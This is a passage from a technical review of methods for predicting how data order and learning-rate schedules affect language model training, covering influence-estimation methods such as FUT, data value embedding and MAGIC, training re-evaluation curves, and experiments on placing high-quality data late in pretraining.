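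FUT reduces computation by reusing the stored pairs for many orders. By this count, it is $N/T$ times as fast as retraining for $N$ orders of $T$ batches. For 1,000 orders, the speedup is 125 with eight batches, close to the largest that Yang and colleagues report (132.6), and about four with 256 batches. For ten orders of 256 batches, retraining would need only about a twenty-fifth as many gradients as FUT.

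### How close the estimates came

Yang and colleagues tested FUT on a 636-million-parameter model with the LLaMA architecture. They trained it for one pass over WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they divided into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they drew ten random orders, trained the model on each, and compared its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) with FUT's estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error and, in brackets, the improvement over a baseline called "Random".

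| Batches | Random | FUT | FUT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0205 | 0.0165 (20%) | 0.0085 (59%) |
| 16 | 0.0917 | 0.0649 (29%) | 0.0703 (23%) |
| 32 | 0.0373 | 0.0290 (22%) | 0.0193 (48%) |
| 64 | 0.0644 | 0.0445 (31%) | 0.0319 (50%) |
| 128 | 0.0575 | 0.0372 (35%) | 0.0284 (51%) |
| 256 | 0.0471 | 0.0205 (56%) | 0.0368 (22%) |

The baseline is easy to beat because it picks a number at random between the lowest and highest of the ten true perplexities. If the true values are spread evenly over that range, a random guess is off by a third of the range on average. Always guessing the midpoint is off by a quarter, so a forecast that ignores order would improve on the baseline by 25%. FUT improves on it by less than that at 8 and 32 batches, as does FUT++ at 16 and 256. The larger gains are more convincing, but each comes from only ten orders, and the paper gives no measure of their uncertainty.

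Yang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation across the ten orders, which would have shown how well FUT ranks them from best to worst. They repeated the test with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 8 and 16 batches, and both versions again beat Random.

The perplexities, between about 1.3 and 1.5, are much lower than language models normally achieve on Wikipedia text. They mean that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of around 70%, even though some of these runs had only eight parameter updates. Counting padding tokens, which are trivial to predict, could produce such values, but the paper does not explain them. It is therefore unclear how much the errors in the table reflect the prediction of actual text.

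### Searching for a better order

Because each estimate takes little compute once the stored terms exist, Yang and colleagues could search for a good curriculum with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps the better half of a group of orders, combines pairs of them into new ones, and occasionally swaps two batches. They then trained the model in the order it chose. For comparison, they also trained it in a random order and in three orders that ranked batches by length, by perplexity under another model, or by the gap in perplexity between a strong and a weak model.

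| Batches | Best of the four other orders | Order chosen with FUT (estimate) | Order chosen with FUT++ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4006 | 1.3996 (1.3963) | 1.3998 (1.3962) |
| 16 | 1.4531 | 1.4536 (1.4314) | 1.4523 (1.4307) |
| 32 | 1.3933 | 1.3909 (1.3823) | 1.3881 (1.3686) |
| 64 | 1.4027 | 1.3785 (1.3838) | 1.3804 (1.3856) |
| 128 | 1.3697 | 1.3412 (1.3446) | 1.3619 (1.3512) |
| 256 | 1.3645 | 1.3378 (1.3551) | 1.3178 (1.3460) |

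With 64 or more batches, both searches found orders that beat all four alternatives in real training. This is the best evidence that FUT's estimates contain useful information about order. With fewer batches the gains were tiny, and every estimate was too low. A search would tend to produce that bias because it favours orders whose perplexity FUT underestimates.

Even the largest gain, 0.047 at 256 batches, is small compared with the variation between random orders. Random's error of 0.0471 implies that the ten true perplexities spanned roughly 0.14. A better comparison would be with the best of many random orders. The genetic algorithm considered at most 256 orders (16 in each of 16 generations). At 256 batches, a developer could have trained the model in all of those orders using about as many gradients as FUT needed.

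Yang and colleagues also used FUT to study how a batch's position in training affects how well the model remembers it. They fixed one of eight batches at a given position, shuffled the others and averaged the final perplexity on the fixed batch. Both the estimates and real retraining showed that the model remembered later batches better. Batches similar to the test data also helped more when they came late, while the position of dissimilar batches had little or no consistent effect. FUT's estimates matched these trends in most cases, but assuming that recent batches count most would have predicted much the same pattern.

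### Following one example through the rest of a run

Wang and colleagues ask the narrower question of how a recorded run's final loss would differ if one example had been missing from one step. In the run with A first, A's step moved the parameter by 0.1. Without it, the step on B would have started at 0 and ended at −0.2 instead of −0.27. A's lasting effect is therefore only 0.07, because B's step would have made up for part of A's absence.

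Their method, data value embedding, calculates this lasting effect for models with many parameters. If $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of example $z$ at step $t$, and $H_k$ is the curvature of the batch at step $k$, the embedding is

$$E_t(z) = \eta_t \left[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] g_t(z)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each factor describes how one later step changes the effect of the missing example. In the one-parameter case there is a single later step, with a factor of 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, and 0.1 × 0.7 gives the correct 0.07. Multiplying the embedding by the final gradient of a test question estimates the change in its loss. TracIn, by comparison, multiplies gradients at saved checkpoints without following their effects through later steps.

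To avoid computing the curvature matrices, Wang and colleagues approximate each one by multiplying the gradients of the examples in the batch by themselves. This leads to a recursion that runs backwards from the end of training:

$$E_t(z) = \eta_t\, g_t(z) - \eta_t \sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z' \in B_k} \left(g_k(z') \cdot g_t(z)\right) E_k(z')$$

Suppose a run uses the same text at each of its last two steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient $g$ whose squared length is 4 both times. The later copy has an embedding of $0.1g$. The earlier copy has $0.1g - 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.1g = 0.06g$, so it counts for 40% less. If the later text had instead been unrelated, with a gradient at right angles to $g$, the earlier text would have kept its full $0.1g$, but Simfluence can't distinguish between these two cases.

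The calculation is practical for a real language model. Wang and colleagues recorded the training of Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text, and compressed the gradients by random projection. The records took up 171 gigabytes. Computing and storing the embeddings was about 16 times as fast as the most efficient implementation of influence functions, and answering a new test question afterwards requires only a gradient and dot products.

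They found that the data mattered most at the beginning and end of training. Influence was very high in a short opening phase, when gradients were large, then fell, stayed low for a long stretch, and slowly rose again. They attribute the low stretch to redundancy with later texts rather than forgetting, because an example's influence fell most when later texts resembled it.

To check the pattern, Wang and colleagues trained models that selected better batches during only part of the run. Selecting data in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting data only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit. These results come from real training, so they don't depend on the accuracy of the embeddings. The influence curve shows influence divided by the learning rate. In these runs, the learning rate rose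 from a low value over the first 2,000 steps and later fell, so the curve overstates the actual influence of the earliest and latest batches.

Direct checks of the embeddings used much smaller models. Wang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then repeated the training, leaving out each of 100 chosen examples in turn. With a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.818 when they removed an example from the last of ten passes, and 0.682 when they removed it from all ten. The last pass is easier because errors have fewer steps to build up. These networks also used plain gradient descent, which the formula assumes, whereas Pythia-410M used AdamW.

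Even with Deng and colleagues' AdamW correction, errors grow with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. On Llama 3.2 1B, raising the learning rate twelvefold cut the corrected method's rank correlation with true effects from 0.665 to 0.276. On small image classifiers, the corrected method ranked examples almost perfectly near the end of training, even at high learning rates.

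### MAGIC and exact derivatives

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove most of these approximations. They give every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculate exactly how a tiny change in each weight would alter the final loss on a test question. The data order, the initial parameters and all other sources of randomness stay fixed. If $f(w)$ is the final test loss with weights $w$, the predicted effect of removing a set of examples $S$ is

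$$f(\text{without } S) - f(\text{with all}) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The calculation starts from the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and works backward through the run. At each step, it restores the model's parameters and Adam's running averages, calculates how the weights of that batch affected the final test loss, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. Because it includes the running averages, the derivative fully accounts for the effect of earlier gradients on later Adam updates.

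Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by retraining models without random subsets of the data. When they removed 1% of the examples, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses across subsets was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. An existing method reached only 0.25 on the image classifier, and existing methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Like AirRep's, each correlation is computed across training sets for a single test example, so differences in difficulty between test examples can't inflate it.

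MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the loss does not change linearly as the data weights move further from 1. MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training for each test question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for large test sets by measuring combinations of questions in one backward calculation and estimating the individual effects from them.

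Even an exact derivative with respect to weights predicts a reordering poorly. A developer could describe swapping A and B as four changes: removing A from the first step and B from the second, then adding each at the other's step. In the one-parameter example, the swap changes the final value from the recorded −0.27 to −0.28. Adding up the derivatives for the four changes gives −0.26, so the estimate moves in the wrong direction.

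The error arises because the derivatives describe small changes to the recorded run, in which the second step always uses B's curvature, whereas after a full swap it would use A's. Sweeney's formula shows that with plain gradient descent, the whole effect of order depends on products of curvatures and gradients, so a mistake in the curvature is as large as the effect itself. FUT gets this example right because it computes the gradient and curvature of the batch that the new order uses. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Wang and colleagues test a swap.

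### Many cheap logs or one detailed record

The methods differ in what a developer has to collect and in what they can estimate from it.

| Method | Computation before the first answer | Records | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simfluence and GPTfluence | About 20 to 30 training runs | Data order and test losses | Loss at every step, for any order |
| FUT | One run, plus gradients equal to about $T$ more | Every checkpoint, and update terms for every batch at every checkpoint | Parameters at every step, for any order of the same batches |
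| Data value embedding | One run, plus a cheaper backward pass | A compressed gradient for each use of each example | Effect of removing an example from one step |
| MAGIC | One run, plus three to five more per test question | Enough saved states to replay the run | Effect of reweighting or removing examples |

Recording one run in detail doesn't necessarily take less compute than keeping simple logs of many runs. For the 64-step COPA and RTE runs, Simfluence needed 22 runs for fitting and validation, while FUT would need about 64 runs' worth of gradients. In return, FUT would cover every possible test question, while Simfluence covers only those whose losses the developer logged. Simfluence can simulate a new selection of examples from its pool, but FUT has update terms only for the batches in its recorded run, so even splitting the same examples into different batches would require new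 terms.

FUT's disadvantage grows with the length of the run. A curriculum of 10,000 batches would need 100 million gradients, as many as 10,000 training runs. Of these methods, only data value embedding looks computationally manageable for pretraining, but it doesn't estimate runs with new data orders.

### Where a local expansion fails

All the methods based on one recorded run assume that the new run stays close to it. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found in *MathaMAGICal* that this assumption can fail within a few hundred steps. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, applied MAGIC, and checked its predictions by retraining without random parts of the data.

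Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative in an 86-million-parameter model grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as the calculation moved backwards. At that rate it grows by a factor of more than $10^{52}$, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but their rank correlations with the true effects were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps, a larger model gave correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Extending a window for the smaller model to 400 steps reduced the correlation to −0.08, but the batch size also changed, so length may not be the only cause.

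If the derivative grows by 0.4% per step, an early change to the parameters doubles about every 174 steps and is 54 times as large after 1,000. Two runs that differ only in one early swap in data order could then end up too far apart for a linear correction to describe the difference.

Data value embedding can miss this growth, which occurs where the true curvature is negative. Its approximation of the curvature is never negative, so unless the learning rate is very high, each later step can only shrink an example's estimated effect or leave it unchanged. The low influence that Wang and colleagues found in the middle of training may therefore be partly due to the approximation. They also prove that the method's error need not grow with the length of the run, but the proof assumes that curvature declines steadily during training and that longer runs use lower learning rates.

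Scores from one run may also be a poor guide to scores in another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 with the original rankings. Broader patterns did carry over, with worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A developer could use such scores to see which kinds of data a model is sensitive to, but not to decide where a particular example should go in a new order.

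A new order can also change whether a model learns a task. In an experiment on an algebraic task, *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that a model trained with random ordering had a test accuracy of 0.30% after more than 5,000 epochs (passes through the data). With two other ordering strategies, the same model, data and optimiser reached 99.5% by epochs 487 and 659. Every checkpoint from the random run would come from a model that had not learned the general rule, so FUT would have to extrapolate from the gradients and curvatures at those checkpoints to a model that had learned it.

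## How the learning rate changes the effect of data order

Pretraining usually ends with a learning rate much lower than its peak, so a late batch moves the parameters far less than it would have earlier. Moving a batch to a different step therefore changes the size of its update as well as the model it acts on. A simulator whose only inputs are a curriculum and a starting loss, such as Simfluence, has no information about the learning rate. In recent pretraining experiments, changing the learning rate alone reversed which of two data orders gave the lower loss.

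Developers lower the learning rate during training because each gradient comes from one batch, so it points only roughly in the direction that would help on all the data. Smaller steps let this random error average out instead of carrying it into the parameters. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that lowering the rate in a straight line to zero consistently beat other schedules when the peak rate was well chosen and the dataset was the best size for the available compute. With this schedule, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only tenfold.

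### What the finished model retains from each batch

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, go back over the training data once a run has finished. They measure the final model's loss on every batch and plot it against the step at which training used that batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{re}(t) = \mathcal{L}(B_t; \theta_T)$$

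The training re-evaluation curve shows the loss of the final parameters $\theta_T$ on each training batch $B_t$, plotted against the step $t$ at which the model trained on it. The batches are random samples of the same data, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally well. In practice, the curve dips, usually late in the run. The final model does about as well on early batches as on text it has never seen.

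The dip in the re-evaluation curve can come before the end. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The curve reached its lowest point before this drop, even though loss on new text kept falling afterward.

AdamW's update rule explains most of this. At each step, AdamW shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds the new update. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $x_t$ is Adam's usual step with its scale adjusted, the rule becomes a running average:

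$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t \lambda\, x_t$$

Applying this repeatedly gives the weight of the update from step $i$ in the final parameters:

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

The factor $\eta_i \lambda$ is the update's initial weight in the average, and the product is the fraction of that weight left after the later steps. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 throughout, the last update has a weight of 0.1 and the one ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.035. If the learning rate instead drops to 1% of its value for the last ten steps, each of those ten updates has a weight of about 0.001, while the update just before the drop has a weight of 0.099. A batch just before the drop therefore counts about a hundred times as much as one just after it.

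This average has a memory of roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Bergsma and colleagues divide that number by the length of the run to get a timescale, $\tau$. Runs with the same $\tau$ had curves of very similar shape, even when they differed in learning rate, weight decay or batch size. Changing Adam's running average of gradients, or even switching it off, hardly affected the shape. That average matters for the order of neighbouring batches, but its memory is typically about ten steps, compared with thousands for weight decay.

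The weights $c_i$ alone exaggerate how much the model retains from early batches. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that an early update suited a model whose parameters have since moved, so it may no longer lower the loss on its own batch. They correct for this with a power of the training fraction $\hat{t}$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{re}(\hat{t}) = 1 - c(\hat{t})^{0.5}\, \hat{t}^{\,m}$$

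When $m$ is larger, data must come later to have a lasting effect. A short formula gives $m$ from $\tau$ and the number of training tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues fitted it to models with 111 million parameters and then applied it to larger ones.

| Model size | 111M | 266M | 610M | 1.7B | 3.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and true curves | 96.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
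| Variation in the best $m$ explained by the formula | 98.9% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 76.7% |

The curves stayed predictable even where the formula for $m$ became less accurate. But one fixed value of $m$ for every run already gave a correlation of 84.1% at 610M, which makes these correlations less impressive. They also measure only the shape of the curve, not its depth. When Bergsma and colleagues applied the formula to a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a smooth curve, the correlation was 94.2%. Refitting the formula to cosine runs raised it to 97.8%.

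### Placing good data at the low point

Bergsma and colleagues tested whether the low point of the re-evaluation curve is a good place for valuable data. They trained 610M-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from a blend rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, loss on held-out code was lowest when the blend came at the curve's low point. This was also the only placement that beat spreading the blend evenly over the run.

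The schedule with the sudden drop is the most informative test, because the best place for the code blend was before the drop. A developer who followed the common advice to save the best data for last would have chosen a worse place. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the best tenth of training was the last. In the same 30 models, loss on general text was highest when the code blend replaced general text at the curve's low point, so the position seems to matter for any kind of data.

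The largest test used a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero. Bergsma and colleagues raised the rate again and trained the model on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion from a maths-rich blend. Starting this blend about 60% of the way through the extra training, near the curve's low point, gave a lower loss on held-out maths pages than putting it at the end. This held at all three peak learning rates they tried, but the gains were small because the blend made up only 0.14% of all the training tokens.

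The highest of those rates produced the deepest dip in the re-evaluation curve, but it left the model worse on maths than before the extra training, even with the better placement. A developer can therefore use the curve to rank positions within one learning-rate schedule, but not to choose between schedules. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that a high rate makes the model memorise its recent batches, which lowers the loss on those batches without helping on new text.

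Their results seem to contradict the finding of Wang and colleagues that the earliest data had a strong influence on the final model, but the two methods measure different things. A low re-evaluation loss means the model has retained something specific to a batch, while Wang and colleagues estimated a batch's effect on other text. An early batch could teach general patterns of language that last long after the model has forgotten the batch itself.

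Unlike Simfluence, the re-evaluation curve is predicted from the learning rate, weight decay and length of the run, not the contents of any batch. It can help choose where to put a block of good data, but it can't identify good examples or predict the final loss.

### Sorting data from worst to best

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested a more drastic reordering. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality by an automatic score. At a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out, high-quality text. The advantage shrank when the rate fell during training, and became negligible when the decrease was long or steep enough. The standard schedule in these experiments lowered the rate 300-fold, so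 the best texts, which came last, produced some of the smallest updates.

One remedy is to keep the learning rate constant and average the last few checkpoints. Averaging partly cancels the random errors in the checkpoints, much as smaller steps would, but the good data still produces full-sized updates. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it towards the end.

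| Learning-rate schedule | Shuffled data | Sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting helped most at the constant rate, where it added 1.0 points. This made the constant rate with sorted data the best combination in the table, even though the constant rate was the weaker of these two schedules on shuffled data. The cosine row fits this pattern less well. With that schedule, sorting raised the benchmark average by 0.6 points but made the validation loss worse. Differences of this size may be partly noise. The largest gain that Luo and colleagues report is about 1.6 points over shuffled data with a standard schedule. They got it by sorting the data, averaging checkpoints and lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak.

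Other developers have seen a similar interaction. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares warmup-stable-decay and cosine schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. The run with the extra data under warmup-stable-decay had the best score of the four, 38.10, but under the cosine schedule the extra data lowered the score slightly. The report attributes this to the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule, which is too low for the model to adapt to the new data. *Puro-2B* (2026) adopted the combination of sorted data, a constant rate late in training and averaged checkpoints for a small model trained on a tight budget.

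### The same data schedules, ranked both ways

Sorting changes the position of every text, so it is hard to see how much it helps to place any one kind of data late. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) uses a simpler design with two kinds of data. Each run starts from a model pretrained on web text and continues training on more web text plus some mathematical text. All runs use the same total number of tokens and the same number of maths tokens, but introduce the maths at different times.

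The paper reports more than 250 runs on two models. The first has 630 million parameters and was pretrained on 200 billion tokens, then trained on 21 billion more, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% were maths. The second is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. It was pretrained on 40 billion tokens, then trained on 4 or 10 billion more.

In most of these runs, training used only web text until a certain step and then switched to a fixed mixture. The supply of maths was limited, so the switch came later when the mixture contained more maths, and latest when it was pure maths. The table shows final losses on held-out maths at the two extremes for the mixture-of-experts model, with 4 billion tokens of continued training, a quarter of them maths.

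| Learning rate | Maths mixed in evenly from the start | All maths in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.6370 | 1.6176 |
| Falling throughout, to a fiftieth of its peak | 1.6349 | 1.7338 |

Saving the maths for last was better by 0.019 with a constant learning rate, but worse by 0.099 with a falling one. Neither gap looks like chance, because three runs of one configuration of this model, each with different training examples, ended within 0.005 of one another.

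A simulator that receives only the data must make the same prediction for both rows. If half its run logs came from each learning-rate schedule, the predictions with the smallest squared error would be the column averages, 1.636 and 1.676. Its predictions would always favour mixing the maths in early, which is the wrong choice at a constant rate. A simulator fitted only to logs with a falling rate would make the same mistake.

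The ranking also reversed in the 630M model at all three amounts of maths. With a constant rate, pure maths at the end always worked best. With a rate that fell throughout, the best mixtures contained 20%, 40% and 70% maths as the total amount rose. The choice of mixture mattered less when maths was plentiful. Under the falling rate, the gap between the best and worst mixtures was 0.068 when maths made up 10% of the tokens and 0.007 when it made up 47.75%.

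*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing ordinary pretraining data into a later, specialised stage can improve performance on the specialised task, and described the right learning-rate schedule as critical. The newer experiments reproduced the benefit with a falling learning rate, but the same mixing did harm when the rate was constant.

They also seem to conflict with the results of Bergsma and colleagues, who found that putting good data in the last tenth of a run worked better than mixing it in evenly when the learning rate fell to zero. In the 630M model with 10% maths, mixing the maths in evenly gave a loss of 1.620, while saving it for last gave 1.679. The length of AdamW's memory may explain much of the difference. With the settings of Bergsma and colleagues, it was about 4,900 steps at the peak rate, in a run of about 48,000, so the effect of code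 from early in the run would have largely faded by the end. In the maths experiments it was 20,000 steps, twice the length of the continued training, so the effect of early maths had little time to fade.

### When the learning rate should start to fall

The experiments then kept the data fixed and varied only the step at which the learning rate began to fall. In the runs below, the 630M model trained for 10,000 steps, and the last 1,000 steps used only maths data.

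| Start of the fall in learning rate | Final loss on maths |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps before the end | 1.6790 |
| 1,200 steps before the end | 1.5512 |
| 1,000 steps before the end, as the maths enters | 1.5394 |
| 400 steps before the end | 1.5156 |
| Never | 1.5420 |

All five runs used the same data schedule, but their losses differed by up to 0.163. This is more than twice the largest difference between mixtures in the same model under a falling learning rate.

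The best result came from keeping the learning rate high for the first 600 steps of maths before lowering it. The paper repeated this kind of comparison 19 times, with both models, different amounts of maths, earlier starting checkpoints and, in two cases, Python code instead of maths. In every comparison, the best schedule started lowering the rate after the specialised data was introduced, and lowered it over the last 10% to 40% of training on that data.

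When the learning rate fell at the best time, the order of the data mattered much less. The paper also tested schedules in which the share of maths rose gradually instead of suddenly. With pure maths at the end and the best learning-rate schedule for each, the gradual and sudden versions differed by less than 0.02 in every setting, and neither was always better.

All these comparisons are based mainly on loss on the specialised data. When the learning rate stayed high enough for the model to learn well from maths data seen late in training, a lower loss on maths usually came with a higher loss on web text. A developer who cares about both might choose a different schedule. The experiments also did not measure performance on downstream tasks.

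### Why the ranking reverses

A simple model reproduces the reversal. Suppose one parameter matters only for maths and starts at a distance of 1 from its best value. A maths batch closes a share of the remaining distance equal to the learning rate. Web batches don't pull the parameter in any direction, but every batch, maths or web, also shifts it by the learning rate times a random number with variance 0.04. A run has four batches, one of them maths. The table gives the expected squared distance from the best value at the end of the run.

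| Learning rates | Maths first | Maths last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.268 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.825 |

At the constant rate, the maths batch halves the distance wherever it comes. It helps more when it comes last, because it then also halves the random shifts left by the web batches. With the falling rate, a maths batch in last place closes only a tenth of the distance, and this drawback far outweighs the benefit of reducing the random shifts.

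The theory in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* works the same way in continuous time, with many parameters. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of maths in the data at time $t$, and let

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

be the total amount of maths training after time $s$, weighted by the learning rate. A parameter that only maths data trains, with curvature $\kappa$ and starting distance $\theta_0$, then contributes the following to the expected final loss:

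$$\frac{\kappa\,\theta_0^2}{2}\, e^{-2\kappa R(0)} + \frac{h \kappa \nu}{2} \int_0^T \eta(s)^2\, e^{-2\kappa R(s)}\, ds$$

Here $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $h$ is the time between steps. The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and the second is the noise that later maths training has not removed. At a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ depends only on the amount of maths, so the timing of the maths can't change the first term. Putting the maths last is then the best schedule, because it makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every $s$, which minimises the second term.

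When the learning rate falls, moving some maths earlier increases $R(0)$ and shrinks the first term. It also leaves less maths training afterwards to remove noise, so the best schedule balances the two effects. The paper proves that saving all the maths for last is no longer optimal if the rate falls linearly and far enough, and maths makes up a small enough share of the data. For the fiftyfold fall in the experiments, the condition holds when that share is below about 62%, which includes all three amounts tested.

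Under further assumptions, the best schedule for a falling learning rate starts with pure web text, adds a growing share of maths as the rate falls, and ends with pure maths. The experiments support this gradual schedule less strongly than they support the reversal. In the 630M model, a sudden switch to the best fixed mixture did slightly better than the best gradual schedule at every amount of maths (1.6108 against 1.6144 at 10%). The theory also assumes plain gradient descent and a quadratic loss, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

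Batch size can also change the ranking of data orders. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse a similar model in which the learning rate stays constant and low-quality data has noisier labels. A larger batch averages out more noise but leaves fewer steps for the same amount of data. If the batch size is constant, the high-quality data works best at the end. If the batches grow in a particular way towards the end of the run, every placement gives the same expected loss.

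Zhu and colleagues used this theory to design a schedule that cuts the batch size when good data enters, keeps it low for a while, and then raises it again. On a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 1.70 points higher with this schedule than with warmup-stable-decay, and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine schedule.

### Theory in place of logs

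These results suggest that a simulator could learn only the effects of the data and leave the effect of the learning-rate schedule to theory, since the schedule is known before a run starts. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that theory can predict this effect. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, they report that a simple model of gradient noise accurately predicts the loss curves of networks of different sizes under various learning-rate schedules.

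They also found that the loss curves of small and large models had nearly the same shape. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on generated images and chess games, each for close to the best number of steps for its size. They then subtracted the loss that no amount of training would remove and divided each curve by its final value. When the learning rate fell to zero over training, the late parts of the rescaled curves differed less between models than the unscaled curves of one model differed between random seeds. A developer could therefore learn the shape from a small model, but would still need to estimate the large model's final loss to forecast its curve.

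A learned simulator has to do more than scale each example's influence by the learning rate, because a falling rate also lowers the loss by reducing noise, whatever the data. In a warmup-stable-decay run, the loss drops quickly once the rate starts to fall. A simulator that only rescaled influences would attribute this drop to the examples that came at that point. Random shuffling would spread the error over all the examples, but in logs of sorted runs, the simulator would attribute the drop to the same late examples every time. Some of the forecasters that learn from run logs take the learning rate as an input.

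Theories of the learning rate don't predict the effect of data order. Qiu and colleagues studied loss curves from runs on a single dataset, without any deliberate ordering. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a combined law, since it models the effects of a falling learning rate and a change of dataset together, but it doesn't cover the order of individual examples.

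Data-mixing laws predict validation loss from the overall proportions of different kinds of data, often using small runs to choose a mixture for a larger one. They therefore predict the same loss for every order of the same data. In the mixture-of-experts runs with 4 billion tokens of continued training, maths always made up a quarter of the data, but the final loss on maths ranged from 1.600 to 1.734, depending on when the maths entered and when the learning rate fell.

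## How much the order of learning depends on the order of data

A training run simulator is useful only if the order of the data affects when or whether a model learns things. Otherwise, a developer could forecast a new run by averaging old ones. In experiments from 2026, models trained on different data often learned things in a similar order, but in one arithmetic task, the order of the examples determined whether a network learned the rule.

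### When a model learns each example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured when models learn to predict individual tokens. The loss on one token in a fixed context usually stays high for a while, falls within a short stretch of training, and then levels off. They fitted each of these curves with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t - \tau_i))\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

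Here $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss after the fall, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the fall, and $\lambda_i$ is its steepness. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the step at which the loss is halfway down.

To test whether learning times depend on the training data, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on a synthetic task called Mano. Each example is an expression made up of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts), and the training loss is computed only on the answer. One training set contained equal numbers of expressions of each length from 1 to 10. In the other, the share of expressions of each length was roughly proportional to one over the square of the length, so about 65% had length 1 and under 1% had length 10.

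Wang, Yang and colleagues compared two training runs of 400,000 steps each. For each test expression, they counted how many others the model had learned before it. The counts from the two runs had a correlation of 0.87, with more scatter among expressions learned late.

This is weaker evidence for a fixed learning order than it looks. The comparison includes only the 5,955 of 10,000 test expressions whose losses fell within the observed period in both runs. It leaves out expressions that the model learned from one mixture but not the other, which are the ones for which the training data mattered most. Expression length could also produce most of the correlation, because the model learned short expressions first. If it learned $k$ equally common lengths strictly one after another, but in a random order within each length, the correlation between two runs would be $1 - 1/k^2$, or 0.89 for three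 lengths.

The counts also don't measure the pace of learning, which a simulator has to predict. The experiment changed the proportions of the data rather than reordering the same examples.

The paper does not compare mixtures for natural text. It shows selected tokens whose losses fell at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, but reports no correlation. Averages over many tokens clearly show that models learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a short context before those that need a long one.

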